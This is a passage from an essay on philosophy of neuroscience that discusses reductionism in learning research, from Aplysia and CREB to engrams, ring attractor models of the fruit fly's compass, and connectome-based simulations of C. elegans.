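Here $V_i$ is how strongly the animal associates cue $i$ with the shock, and the sum covers every cue present on that trial. The number $\lambda$ is the largest total strength the shock can support, and $k$ sets the speed of learning. The bracketed term measures how surprising the shock is. With $\lambda = 100$ and $k = 0.5$, five trials with the siphon alone raise its strength to 50, 75, 87.5, 93.8 and 96.9. When the siphon and mantle are then presented together, the bracketed term is only 3.1, so each cue gains about 1.6, which brings the total to 100 and stops further learning. Without the earlier training, the bracketed term would have started at 100 and the mantle would have gained 50.

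Hawkins and Kandel suggested that the slug's facilitator neurons could do this subtraction. In the circuit they proposed, the siphon's sensory neurons also excite the facilitators, and conditioning strengthens those synapses too. After training, touching the siphon is enough to make the facilitators fire. That firing comes too early to produce much learning about the mantle, because the mantle's sensory neurons have only just become active. When the shock arrives, the facilitators are less responsive because they have just fired, so they release little serotonin at the time when it could produce learning. Their remaining response to the shock corresponds to the bracket in the equation.

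The same circuit produces second-order conditioning. If a touch elsewhere regularly precedes the siphon touch, the response to that first touch should strengthen, because the siphon touch now excites the facilitators much as a shock does. Hawkins and Kandel also derived generalisation to similar cues, the fading of a learned response when shocks stop, and weaker learning when extra shocks occur without a preceding cue.

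The evidence for these claims is uneven. Experimenters had measured habituation, sensitisation and the effect of pairing in identified cells, but Hawkins and Kandel derived the rest by reasoning from the circuit. Three years later, Mark Gluck and Richard Thompson turned that reasoning into a computer model. It reproduced many of the basic features of conditioning, but needed an extra assumption about the shape of the learning curve to produce lasting blocking. Behavioural experiments gave some support. *Aplysia* learn less when experimenters add unannounced shocks, and another mollusc, the garden slug *Limax*, shows blocking. Neither result shows that the facilitators do the subtracting. The alphabet was therefore a how-possibly model of blocking, though its components had a much firmer basis in real cells than those of the cricket robot did in 2000.

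### The argument for ruthless reductionism

Kandel and Hawkins thought their results had implications beyond slugs. In *The Biological Basis of Learning and Individuality* (1992), they described the merging of neurobiology with cognitive psychology as a new framework for examining perception, language, memory and conscious awareness.

The philosopher John Bickle makes the boldest case of this sort in *Reducing mind to molecular pathways* (2006). He defends a "ruthless reductionism" on which molecular neuroscience can explain cognition and complex behaviour directly. Experimenters manipulate a molecule inside neurons, then measure the animal's behaviour with tests that psychologists already accept for memory or attention. If the behaviour changes as predicted, they have linked the molecule to the mind without first having to explain everything in between. Mechanists welcome the same experiments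 but want the explanation to include the intervening circuits and brain regions.

Bickle (2021), in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, takes CREB as the main example. Neuroscientists had known for decades that drugs that stop cells from making proteins prevent long-term memories from forming but leave learning and short-term memory intact. Because these drugs act on all proteins, researchers needed more selective interventions to find out which ones matter. In several of these experiments, they measured long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of synapses after strong stimulation.

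| Intervention | What it impaired | What stayed normal |
|---|---|---|
| DNA fragments that trap CREB-like proteins, in *Aplysia*, sensory neurons in a dish | Long-term strengthening of the synapse by serotonin | Short-term strengthening |
| Deletion of two forms of CREB in mice | The late phase of LTP; long-term memory on several tasks | The early phase of LTP; short-term memory |
| An extra gene that holds PKA inactive, mainly in the forebrain of mice | The late phase of LTP; long-term memory of the place where shocks occurred | The early phase of LTP; short-term memory of the place; fear memory that depends on the amygdala |

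The same pathway therefore matters in animals whose ancestors separated more than 500 million years ago. The mice also failed only the long-term tests, whereas a mouse that was merely ill or unable to feel the shock would fail the short-term tests too.

CREB also influences which neurons take part in a memory. Sheena Josselyn, working in Alcino Silva's laboratory, used a virus to give extra copies of the CREB gene to about 15 per cent of the neurons in a mouse's lateral amygdala, a region important for learning fear. Training a mouse to fear a tone normally activates about 25 per cent of the neurons there. Neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as the others to be active when the mouse recalled its fear. When the virus instead carried a gene that interfered with CREB, the affected neurons were only a twelfth as likely as the others to be active.

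Josselyn's laboratory later killed the neurons with extra CREB after training, and the mice permanently lost the fear. Killing a similar number of neurons at random had no effect. A team led by Yu Zhou temporarily silenced such neurons, which weakened the memory until the neurons could fire again.

These results make a strong case for reductionism. By acting on molecules and cells, researchers can change whether a memory lasts, bias which cells hold it, switch it off and erase it. Few psychological theories give anyone that much control. In the slug, researchers can follow most of the chain from a shock to a stronger synapse, and the alphabet suggests how the same parts might produce further features of learning. A reductionist can reasonably expect more such results as techniques improve.

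The mouse experiments, however, intervene on CREB and measure behaviour, so they show that CREB affects behaviour without showing all the steps in between. Bickle reports that researchers have no consensus on what the genes switched on by CREB do in LTP or in fixing memories. More receptors move into strengthened synapses, but nobody has shown that this movement requires CREB.

### Borrowed concepts

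Philosophers have also questioned whether even a complete chain would explain the mind by neurobiology alone, as the radical neuron doctrine says. Gold and Stoljar, in *A Neuron Doctrine in the Philosophy of Neuroscience* (1999), chose Kandel's account as the best example a supporter of the doctrine could offer. They grant that it is correct as neurobiology but argue that it is not purely neurobiological.

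Gold and Stoljar contrast reduction with implementation. Physicists reduced temperature to the motion of molecules, and could now in principle do without the concept of temperature. An account of implementation shows how a physical system carries out a function that another theory has already described, and makes little sense without that theory. They consider Kandel's account an implementation because it relies on the psychology of conditioning to say what the synapses achieve.

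Their evidence comes from experiments that Rescorla reviewed. In one, two groups of rats both heard a tone together with shocks, but one group also received shocks without the tone. Only the other group, for which the tone was informative, learned to fear it. In another, birds first learned that a red square meant food, then learned about a second shape that came before the red square. They learned much faster if the second shape was the outline of a square than if it was a triangle. An animal's response also depends on the signal. A rat freezes at a tone that signals shock, but tries to bury a prod that signals shock.

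Gold and Stoljar conclude that the reductionist faces a dilemma. If Kandel's account covers only the transfer of a response from one stimulus to another, it leaves out most of what psychologists now mean by conditioning. If it is compatible with any theory of what the animal learns, it can't replace the correct theory.

Hawkins and Kandel's blocking circuit partly answers Gold and Stoljar, who find it hard to see how a change at a synapse could capture surprise. The circuit's facilitators track surprise by responding less to a shock that the slug has been led to expect. If the circuit is right, neurons compute how surprising the shock is, so we don't have to assume an unexplained ability to be surprised. The circuit might also account for the rats, whose extra shocks made the tone uninformative. It can't explain the birds' behaviour, because no part of it represents one shape as belonging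 to another.

An experiment with rabbits shows why the psychological description still matters. Rabbits can learn to blink at a tone that comes before a puff of air to the eye. As they learn, the cerebellum increasingly inhibits the brainstem cells that signal the puff. In 1998, Jeansok Kim, David Krupa and Richard Thompson blocked this inhibition with a drug while adding a light to the tone. The earlier training would normally have prevented the rabbits from learning about the light, but with the drug they learned about it. Rabbits therefore seem to subtract what they expect from what happens, as the slug's circuit was supposed to, but with different neurons. Rescorla and Wagner's rule describes what the two circuits have in common, which a description of either one alone would leave out.

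Some philosophers think this standard for reduction is too strict. In his reply, *The Churchlands' Neuron Doctrine*, John Sutton calls Gold and Stoljar's version of the radical doctrine "ludicrously strong" because it bars neurobiologists from using ideas such as representation and information. He thinks reductions in biology are partial and patchy, with causal links between several levels, and that an account can borrow from psychology and still be reductive. In *Two radical neuron doctrines* (1999), Alex Byrne and David Hilbert take seriously a weaker doctrine, on which neurobiology might one day explain the mind without being the only science that can.

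Sutton is right that borrowing a concept is not a defect, because anyone explaining a behaviour has to describe it first, and the description will usually come from people who study behaviour. But accepting partial reduction means giving up the claim that psychology is only a placeholder until the neurobiology is complete, which is what made the programme radical.

### Knowing how to break a memory

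In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues accept that interventions on neurons reveal causes, but argue that knowing how to change something is different from understanding it. They think researchers discover the component processes of a behaviour mainly by carefully analysing tasks and what animals do in them, and that this work should usually come before the search for neurons.

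One of their examples is chess, which nobody would try to learn by studying what the pieces are made of. If the pieces were too heavy for a child to lift, lighter ones would let the child play, but knowing this would not help anyone understand the rules. Another example is a study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running three classic video games. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some that were essential to only one game. Calling these *Donkey Kong* transistors would be a mistake, because each does a simple job that is not specific to that game. Because the researchers already knew how the chip worked, they could see that their results did not explain it.

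Much the same could be said of CREB. The mice without it came from a laboratory studying the liver, where CREB also regulates genes. Long-term memory needs CREB as a computer game needs a particular transistor, and knowing this doesn't tell us what else memory needs.

Krakauer and colleagues also give an example of neuroscientists reading a psychological ability into their recordings. Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers inferred that these neurons enable the monkey to understand the other's intention, without independently testing whether the monkey understood anything.

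The *Aplysia* work stands up to this criticism fairly well. Kandel's group started from well-defined forms of learning, and compared paired with unpaired stimuli because psychologists had shown that the comparison matters. The mouse experiments would likewise mean little without the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, which behavioural researchers had established. Even Bickle's recipe of intervening and then measuring relies on psychologists' tests for the measurement. But work on cells also gave psychologists a reason to reconsider how sensitisation relates to conditioning, which is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that behaviour must always come first.

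### How secure are the parts?

A reductionist explanation also has to identify the right neurons. The usual test is to silence a neuron and see whether the behaviour stops, then activate it and see whether the behaviour starts. Parker argues that both results can mislead, even when the intervention affects only its intended target. A neuron that normally drives a behaviour may seem unnecessary because another takes over when it is silenced. A neuron may also seem sufficient on its own when it works only by recruiting several others.

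Feedback makes it even harder to infer what a neuron does by manipulating it. In one of Parker's simulations, a driver neuron excites an output neuron and an inhibitory neuron, which inhibits the output neuron. Activating the inhibitory neuron reduces the output. But if the output neuron also excites the driver, the output oscillates. When the output falls, the driver gets less excitation and excites the inhibitory neuron less, so the output rises again and the cycle repeats. An experimenter who didn't know about the feedback might conclude that the inhibitory neuron generates rhythms. The disturbance can also spread to neurons that the inhibitory neuron doesn't contact, an effect neurologists call diaschisis.

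Parker writes that errors and gaps remain after decades of work even in what researchers now call "simpler" nervous systems. In *Aplysia*, for example, the textbook diagram of the gill reflex has a handful of cells, but in 1989 Dejan Zecevic and colleagues recorded from the ganglion with voltage-sensitive dyes and found hundreds of neurons active during the reflex. The synapses that Kandel's group studied do change with learning, but it is unclear from these recordings how much of the change in behaviour comes from those synapses. The early account also placed conditioning entirely on the sensory neuron's side of the synapse, but later work found that the motor neuron's side contributes too.

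The reply is that nobody should rely on a single intervention. A mouse that lacks CREB from conception has had its whole development in which to compensate. But temporary silencing in an adult gives it little time to do so, and killing an equal number of random neurons controls for the general effects of damage. When these methods agree, Parker's alternatives become less likely. The case for CREB is strong for this reason. It is a case about one component, though, and a list of secure components falls well short of a circuit. To describe a circuit, researchers need to know the connections and the properties of each cell as well, and Parker cites an estimate that fully characterising a system of 1,000 components that all interact would take 2,000 years. (Real neurons don't all connect to one another, so this exaggerates the problem.)

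### Engrams as a test of reduction

The dispute has since moved to the search for engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. Experimenters can label the neurons that are active while a mouse learns and later switch them on with light, a technique called optogenetics. This can make the mouse freeze as if it were remembering a shock.

One of these experiments complicates the account that began with *Aplysia*. In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues trained mice to fear a box, then gave them a drug that stops protein synthesis. As expected, the mice later showed no fear of the box, and the labelled neurons lacked the stronger synapses that training normally produces. But when the researchers activated those neurons with light, the mice froze, so something about the memory had survived without the strengthening. Perhaps the pattern of connections between the neurons stores the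 memory, and stronger synapses are necessary to recall it in the ordinary way. Whether or not that is right, a molecule can be necessary for an animal to pass a memory test without being part of how the brain stores the memory.

In *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) consider what such experiments can establish. They argue that methodological reductionism, the practice of intervening on cells and molecules to find causes, is indispensable. They reject explanatory reductionism, the view that the lowest-level parts are enough for a full explanation, because they think it is premature and probably insufficient for memory. They also point out that the interventions succeeded partly because psychologists and researchers studying whole brain regions had already shown where to look.

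They reply to Bickle that better cellular evidence doesn't make the cell the level at which the brain implements memory. That level could equally be a population of neurons, and researchers have to find out which it is. They compare a neuron to a drummer who plays in a rock band and a jazz quartet. Both groups are real and neither is part of the other, and knowing everything about the drummer would not tell you which group was playing.

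Mace and colleagues suggest that researchers should treat an engram as a pattern of causes that different sets of cells can realise, rather than as a fixed physical object. This resembles the interpretation of the crab results that all healthy crabs share one mechanism despite their different conductances. But if almost any set of cells could realise an engram, no experiment could show that a proposed engram was wrong, so the pattern needs a definition strict enough to exclude some candidates. The crab researchers could supply such a definition because they had 15 measured features of a rhythm to test against. Memory researchers have fewer measures, mostly how much a mouse freezes and how long it spends in one corner of a pool.

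### From a reflex to cognition

How far the explanation of learning in *Aplysia* generalises depends on what made it possible. Researchers could find the same neurons in every animal, and the learning took place in the pathway that produces the behaviour, so a stronger synapse led fairly directly to a stronger withdrawal. Neither condition holds when a person remembers a conversation. Gold and Stoljar add that a century of sophisticated research had not answered all the theoretical questions about conditioning, one of the simplest forms of learning, so they expect accounts of more complex abilities to need more psychology.

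The molecular findings have generalised well. The slug work predicted that CREB would matter for memory in mice, and that prediction could have failed. It is reasonable to expect that human memories also depend on similar pathways. The alphabet has generalised less well, because the rabbit's circuit shows that a different arrangement of neurons can produce the same higher-order feature. Extending the programme to cognition would require deriving a cognitive ability from the cellular parts and then finding the proposed circuit at work in an animal that has the ability.

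Even then, a molecular pathway would not explain what a memory is about, which any account of memory has to do. Extra CREB in Josselyn's mice helped determine which neurons held the memory, but it did not affect whether the mice feared a tone or a light. That depended on what had happened to them and on which signals reached those neurons. A person may need the same molecules as the slug to remember a friend's promise, and would need them just as much if the friend had promised something else.

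## The fly's sense of direction: a simple model that the anatomy bore out

A fruit fly keeps track of roughly which way it is facing even when it can't see, as you do with your eyes shut. Researchers can read the remembered direction from which of the fly's neurons are active. Theorists working from recordings in rats had described a very similar circuit about 20 years before researchers found the fly's.

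In 1984 James Ranck reported neurons in the rat's brain that fire rapidly only when the head points in a particular direction. Each of these head direction cells has its own preferred direction and responds over a range of about 90°. The preferred direction stays the same wherever the rat stands, so the cell can't simply be responding to the sight of a nearby object. The cells keep working for a while in the dark, although their preferred directions gradually drift. Whenever experimenters recorded from two cells at once, anything that shifted one cell's preferred direction shifted the other's by the same amount.

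### A ring on paper

In 1995, *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, by Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, proposed a circuit that would behave like this. Its head direction cells can be pictured in a circle, in order of preferred direction.

1. Cells with similar preferred directions excite one another, and cells with very different ones inhibit one another. The only stable pattern is a single cluster of active cells, or "bump", with the rest of the ring almost silent.
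2. The position of the bump represents the rat's heading. The cells in the bump keep one another active, so it persists without outside input. The connections are the same all the way round, so the bump can rest anywhere.
3. Two more groups of cells, the left and right rotation cells, receive signals from the head direction cells at the same point on the circle and from the balance organs of the inner ear. A rotation cell fires only when both signals arrive together.
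4. Each right rotation cell excites the head direction cells just to its right. When the rat turns right, the right rotation cells at the bump fire and pull the bump that way. A faster turn moves it faster.

An attractor is a state that a system settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. This circuit has a ring of them, so theorists call it a ring attractor. Zhang (1996), in *Representation of spatial orientation by the intrinsic dynamics*, developed a mathematical theory of how head direction cells could hold a bump of activity.

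Nobody had seen a circuit like this in any brain. Skaggs and colleagues drew the circles only to make the model easier to follow, and wrote that the real cells were not laid out that way. They wanted the simplest design that fitted the data, and warned that "the reality is sure to be more complicated than this model". But they did say that a rotation cell could be recognised because it should fire only when the rat faces one particular direction and turns one particular way, and other researchers had already recorded cells like that in rats. They also proposed putting hot or cold water in the ear, in the dark, to stimulate the balance organs. This should send the bump round and round, and each head direction cell should fire in regular bursts.

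### Four neurons and a turn

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, put the whole scheme into one equation:

$$\tau\frac{dh_j}{dt} = -h_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \left[J_I + J_E\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k) + v\sin(\theta_j-\theta_k)\right] r_k + c$$

Here $h_j$ is the total input to neuron $j$, and $\theta_j$ is its preferred heading. The firing rate $r_k$ equals $h_k$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. $J_I$ is negative and inhibits every neuron equally. The term with $J_E$ excites neurons with similar preferred headings and inhibits those with opposite ones. The turning speed $v$ strengthens connections in one direction round the ring and weakens them in the other, which reproduces the effect of the rotation cells. The constant $c$ is a steady input to every neuron.

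Take four neurons that prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, with $J_E = 4$, $J_I = -4$, $c = 1$ and $\tau$ = 0.1 seconds. Suppose only the neurons for 0° and 90° are active, with rates $h_1$ and $h_2$. When the animal isn't turning, both follow the same equation:

$$\tau\frac{dh_1}{dt} = \tau\frac{dh_2}{dt} = 1 - (h_1 + h_2)$$

The two rates rise or fall together until they add up to 1, and the difference between them never changes. Any pair of rates that adds up to 1 will therefore persist, such as 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.5 and 0.5. Each such pair represents a heading. For 0.8 and 0.2, the heading is 14°, the angle whose tangent is 0.2/0.8.

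When the animal turns with $v = 0.4$, the 0° neuron excites the 90° neuron and the 90° neuron inhibits the 0° neuron, so the difference between their rates falls by about 1 every second. After half a second the rates are about 0.55 and 0.45, which gives a heading of 39°. After one second they are 0.3 and 0.7, which gives 67°. If the turn stops there, the bump stays at 67°. If it continues, the 180° neuron starts firing just as the 0° neuron falls silent, and the same process carries the bump through the next quarter of the circle.

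### A bump in a real ring

In 2015, Seelig and Jayaraman reported such a bump in fruit flies in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while it walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen whose picture rotated as the fly turned. A protein in some of its neurons glowed when they were active. Each of these "compass neurons" branches into one wedge of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, so the ring that Skaggs and colleagues had drawn for convenience physically exists in the fly.

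A single bump, about 80° wide, moved round the doughnut as the fly turned. When the screen showed several shapes instead of one stripe, there was still only one bump, no wider than before, so the neurons were not mapping everything the fly saw. When the experimenters moved the stripe more or less than the fly's turning would have, the bump nearly always followed the stripe. In the dark it followed the fly's turning, with errors that built up over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds.

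All this fits a ring attractor, but Seelig and Jayaraman called the evidence only suggestive. They didn't know how the compass neurons were connected, and pointed out that each neuron might sustain its own activity without input from its neighbours. More than one mechanism can fit the same neural activity, just as more than one can fit the same behaviour.

### Replacing the bump with light

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used optogenetics to create an artificial bump by aiming a laser at a chosen place on the ring. Several rival accounts of the natural bump predict different results.

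| Rival account | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron sustains its own activity | The old bump survives beside the new one | The old bump faded and disappeared |
| The compass neurons only copy another circuit | The original heading returns when the laser goes off | The artificial bump stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly |
| The bump only blocks visual signals to the rest of the ring | Two places lit directly both stay active | A strong enough light at one place always suppressed the other |
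| The neurons compete and the winner takes all, with no links between neighbours | The bump sometimes jumps to a distant place | It drifted gradually round the ring |

Kim and colleagues then compared two kinds of ring attractor. In the "global" model, the influence of one neuron on another varies as a cosine all the way round the ring. In the "local" model, excitation reaches only near neighbours and inhibition is equally strong everywhere. Both produce a single, lasting bump of the right width, so the observations up to then could not distinguish them. In the global model, though, making the bump jump farther takes a stronger input, while in the local model the same strength is enough for a jump of any distance.

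The experimenters therefore created a bump with the laser, stimulated a second spot either 90° or 180° away, and raised the power until the bump jumped. The power needed did not differ significantly between the two distances, which favours the local model. This would be weak evidence on its own, because a small experiment can miss a real difference, but the input needed was also smaller than the global model required and close to what the local model required. *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (Simons Foundation, 2017) quotes Vivek Jayaraman, whose laboratory did the work, as calling it "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

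The experiment measured only the net effect of one part of the ring on another. It didn't show which cells carry the inhibition or what moves the bump when the fly turns.

### The neurons that turn the compass

In 2017, two teams identified the neurons that move the bump. Green, Adachi and colleagues, in *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila*, and Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, both started from the shapes of the cells. The compass neurons run from the ellipsoid body to the handlebar-shaped protocerebral bridge, where the bump appears once in each half. Another set of neurons runs from the bridge back to the ellipsoid body, but each ends one step round the ring from where its signal came from. Seen from behind the fly, neurons from the left half of the bridge are displaced clockwise, and those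 from the right half anticlockwise.

When the fly turns right, these shifting neurons become more active in the right half of the bridge. They excite the compass neurons one step anticlockwise of the bump, which moves the bump there. The compass neurons at the new position then excite the next shifting neurons along, and the process repeats until the fly stops turning. The bump turns the opposite way to the fly, much as a compass needle seems to swing the opposite way when you turn.

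The fly's shifting neurons match the rotation cells proposed in 1995, including their offset connections. To test the idea, Turner-Evans and colleagues recorded from these neurons while flies walked in the dark. The difference in activity between the left and right groups followed the fly's turning speed, with an average correlation of 0.65 across ten flies. Single neurons fired about 5.6 more spikes a second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns the other way.

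Green and colleagues also gave the shifting neurons a protein that impairs their synapses when warm. In one fly, warming reduced the correlation between turning speed and bump speed from 0.78 to 0.36, compared with a fall from 0.75 to 0.64 in a fly whose shifting neurons were unaffected. Tracking got worse in the dark but showed no consistent impairment when the flies could see a stripe, as you would expect if landmarks reach the ring by another route. When the team stimulated a few shifting neurons on one side of the bridge, the bump moved to the position expected from the wiring.

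The connections in the fly's compass circuit still had to be tested, because biologists had inferred them from cells that overlap, as they still do for the cricket's song circuit. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, tested 70 pairs of cell types in this part of the brain by activating one type with light and checking the other for a response. Anatomists then traced the complete compass circuit, and others later traced the whole brain. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), a review, concludes that the wiring and the recordings together show the design that theorists had proposed, in which copies of the bump return to the ring with an offset.

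### How small can the ring be?

The core of the fly's network has only about 50 neurons, according to Nautilus' *The Power of Small Brain Networks* (2024), and many of them share a preferred heading, so the ring has just 8 or 16 distinct positions. Theorists had usually assumed that a ring attractor needs many neurons, because with only a few, the bump of activity should settle at a few favoured positions.

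Noorman and colleagues looked for signs of this coarseness in ten flies walking in darkness. If the ring were coarse, the bump should drift towards the same few positions whenever the fly stopped, fail to follow slow turns, and move unevenly during fast ones. They saw none of these effects in several of the flies. Seelig and Jayaraman had earlier found that the bump did not follow very small or slow movements, so how well it tracks movement evidently varies, though some of the variation may come from having the flies walk on a ball with their heads fixed.

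Noorman and colleagues then showed mathematically that a small ring of $N$ neurons can hold a bump at every heading, provided that the strength $J_E$ exactly equals one of $N - 3$ values.

| Neurons in the ring | Values of $J_E$ that allow every heading |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 7.24, 2.76 |
| 6 | 12, 4, 2.4 |

Four is therefore the minimum for this kind of wiring. The cost is precision. If $J_E$ in the four-neuron ring is 3.6 instead of 4, the difference between the two active neurons no longer persists. It shrinks at a rate of

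$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(1 - \frac{3.6}{4}\right) = 1 \text{ per second}$$

so about 63 per cent of it disappears every second. A heading of 14° becomes 32° after one second and 40° after two, on its way to 45°. An error of 10 per cent in one number has reduced the ring to storing four headings. Larger rings are more forgiving. Doubling the number of neurons while keeping $J_E$ at 4 doubles the error that a ring can tolerate for the same rate of drift, and also doubles its resistance to random noise.

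Noorman and colleagues wanted to know what small rings can do and said that they weren't trying to model the fly's circuit in detail, so their result doesn't mean that a fly, or any other animal, keeps its heading with four neurons. Their cosine connections are global, a type that Kim and colleagues' results had counted against, though simulations with other connection patterns also produced bumps that didn't drift. Nobody knows whether the fly depends on such fine tuning. The bump in real flies also drifted less than expected from the noisy model, so something the equation leaves out, perhaps a property of the individual neurons, steadies it.

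*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) raises a more general problem. Almost any change to the connections destroys a perfect ring attractor, even in the small model of the fly. No living circuit can match the equations exactly, so the claim that a fly has a ring attractor has to mean that its bump drifts slowly enough for the fly's purposes.

### What the early models missed

Green and colleagues found two types of shifting neuron. One is most active on the leading edge of the moving bump and begins to respond before the bump moves. The other, which the 1995 model did not need, is most active on the trailing edge and responds late. When the experimenters blocked the shifting neurons more strongly, the bump became dim or blurred, which suggests that these neurons help to sustain the bump as well as move it. Skaggs and colleagues had assumed that the head direction cells' own connections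 hold the bump in place and that the rotation cells only move it.

The physical layout differs too. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* notes that earlier models passed the bump between rings, whereas the fly passes it between a ring and a straight structure. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the wiring of the fly and the locust and found that both could work as ring attractors, though with different patterns of inhibition. The fly's version responds faster to turns, and the locust's copes better with noise.

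Some of these details may serve a purpose that the early theorists weren't considering. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) analyses a ring of 25 model neurons and finds an input pattern that resembles the fly's two opposed groups of shifting neurons, which balance each other when the fly is still. The anatomy was already known, so this is weaker support than a prediction would have been.

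The classic models also don't explain how an animal corrects its gain, the ratio between how far it turns and how far the bump moves. *Continuous Bump Attractor Networks Require Explicit Error Coding for Gain Recalibration* argues that the network would need a signal representing its own error to do this.

A mechanism other than a ring attractor could also produce the bump. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes a circuit of oscillating neurons in which the timing between two groups stores the heading. Its activity, averaged over a cycle, looks exactly like a ring attractor's bump, and the circuit tolerates some changes to its connections that would ruin a ring attractor. The glow that Seelig and Jayaraman measured takes about 0.4 seconds to fade, so it would blur any much faster oscillation into a steady bump. Electrical recordings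 from several compass neurons at once would better distinguish the two mechanisms.

### Mammals without a ring

Head direction cells in rats inspired the theory, but nobody has found an anatomical ring of these cells or measured how they are connected. The activity of mammalian head direction cells does form a more abstract ring. If you record from many cells at once and treat each pattern of activity as a point, the points lie along a closed loop, and the network's state moves around the loop as the animal turns.

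The theory requires only that the neurons be connected in a ring. Each neuron in the worked example depends only on which others it connects to, so scattering the four across the brain would make no difference as long as the connections stayed the same. The lack of a visible ring in rats is therefore no evidence against a ring attractor, but it means biologists don't have the layout that made the fly's circuit so easy to test.

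The connections may also be different in rodents. Song and Wang (2005), in *Angular Path Integration by Moving "Hill of Activity"*, cite evidence that the rodent signal originates in a loop between two separate groups of neurons. They built a model whose bump persists and moves even though its neurons do not excite one another, as they do in the 1995 circuit. The fly is evidence that evolution can produce a ring attractor, which makes one in rats more plausible, but we can't infer from it which kind rats have.

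### Why this inference succeeded

Many mechanisms could keep track of a heading in the dark, so the fly's ability to do it was little evidence for a ring attractor. The theory gained support because it also predicted what individual cells should do and where their connections should go. Biologists could check these predictions in the fly, which the theorists had not been studying and whose wiring nobody could have used to adjust the model.

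The prediction was somewhat less bold than this makes it sound. Rats were already known to have cells like the rotation cells when Skaggs and colleagues wrote, and anatomists had described the shapes of the fly's shifting neurons before 2017. The two teams noticed the offset in published drawings and recognised it from the old models. The experiments that followed were a harder test of the theory. The left and right shifting neurons might not have responded to the fly's turns, or the bump might have tracked the turns just as well with those neurons blocked. Either result would have counted heavily against the theory.

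The fly model's success also doesn't show that simple models can generally be trusted. People remember the ones that turned out well, and the cricket robot's circuit was just as simple. Skaggs and colleagues reported no simulated behaviour, so the cricket circuit would have looked more likely to be right if judged by behaviour alone.

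## Simulating whole nervous systems: the worm and the fly

The fly's compass is a small part of its brain, and theorists knew what to look for before anyone traced its connections. A more ambitious project is to model an entire nervous system from its wiring diagram, with a simple unit for each neuron, and see whether the model reproduces the animal's behaviour. The obvious candidate is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. When scientists first mapped all its synapses in 1986, many hailed the map as a blueprint for the flow of signals, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*.

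The map shows which neurons connect and through how many contacts. It mostly doesn't show how strong each connection is, or even whether it excites or inhibits. Even if the only unknown were whether each of 7,000 connections excites or inhibits, there would be about $10^{2107}$ possibilities.

### Twenty-seven ways up a salt gradient

Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, used artificial evolution to fill in the unknowns for one behaviour. The worm eats bacteria that release salt. As it crawls, it swings its head from side to side and gradually curves towards the saltier side.

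Izquierdo and Beer had to choose which neurons to include, because the paths from all the chemical-sensing neurons to the motor neurons of the head and neck include 91 per cent of the nervous system. They kept the two sensory neurons that matter most for sensing salt, one likely class of motor neuron, and the shortest routes between them, counting only connections with at least two contacts. This left ten neurons: the two sensory neurons, two called AIY, two called AIZ and four motor neurons. The model supplied the rhythm of the head swings to the motor neurons from outside, so the circuit didn't have to produce it.

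The evolutionary algorithm scored simulated worms on how well they approached the salt, and bred new parameter values from the best scorers for 300 generations. Of 100 runs, 17 failed, and Izquierdo and Beer analysed the 27 best. The best simulated worms also resembled real worms in ways the algorithm had not selected for, such as turning in proportion to how steeply the salt changed across their path.

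All 27 models steer by the same rule. If the salt rises while the head swings left, the circuit makes the next bend to the right shallower, so the track veers left. If the salt falls during that swing, the circuit makes the next bend deeper, and the track veers right.

The neurons in between follow the rule in different ways. A signal crosses three synapses on its way from a sensory neuron to a motor neuron, and each synapse can be excitatory or inhibitory, which gives eight combinations. Four of them pass on a rise in salt as excitation and the other four as inhibition. Two excitatory synapses followed by an inhibitory one therefore have the same overall effect as three inhibitory synapses. The two AIY cells also divide the work differently from model to model, and Izquierdo and Beer worked out how to tell which arrangement a real worm has.

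| How the AIY cells share the work | Effect of killing one | Effect of killing the other |
|---|---|---|
| One cell responds to all changes in salt | Steering gets much worse | None |
| Each cell responds to a different range of changes | Steering gets partly worse | Steering gets worse by a different amount |
| Both cells respond to all changes | Steering gets worse | Steering gets worse by a similar amount |

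This makes good use of degeneracy, because differences among the models' predictions show which experiments are worth doing. But the 27 models are only a sample of how-possibly models, and all of them leave out most of the worm. Biologists had already killed both AIY cells in real worms, but that experiment can't be compared with the model because removing both cells cuts the model's only route from sensor to muscle. Dropping the two-contact requirement alone would bring back 13 more neurons. A later model based on the connectome also left many candidates. In *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk* (2022), 108 of 300 evolved versions succeeded.

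### The same command from different neurons

The ensemble suggests that two worms could behave alike while their neurons did different things. Brennan and Proekt (2019), in *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, found this in recordings from real worms. Earlier researchers had recorded about 100 neurons at once in each of five genetically identical worms and identified the same 15 in every worm. One of the 15, RIML, helps trigger backward crawling. Its activity during backward commands was consistent within each worm but differed between worms, so the average across all five did not resemble the activity in any single worm.

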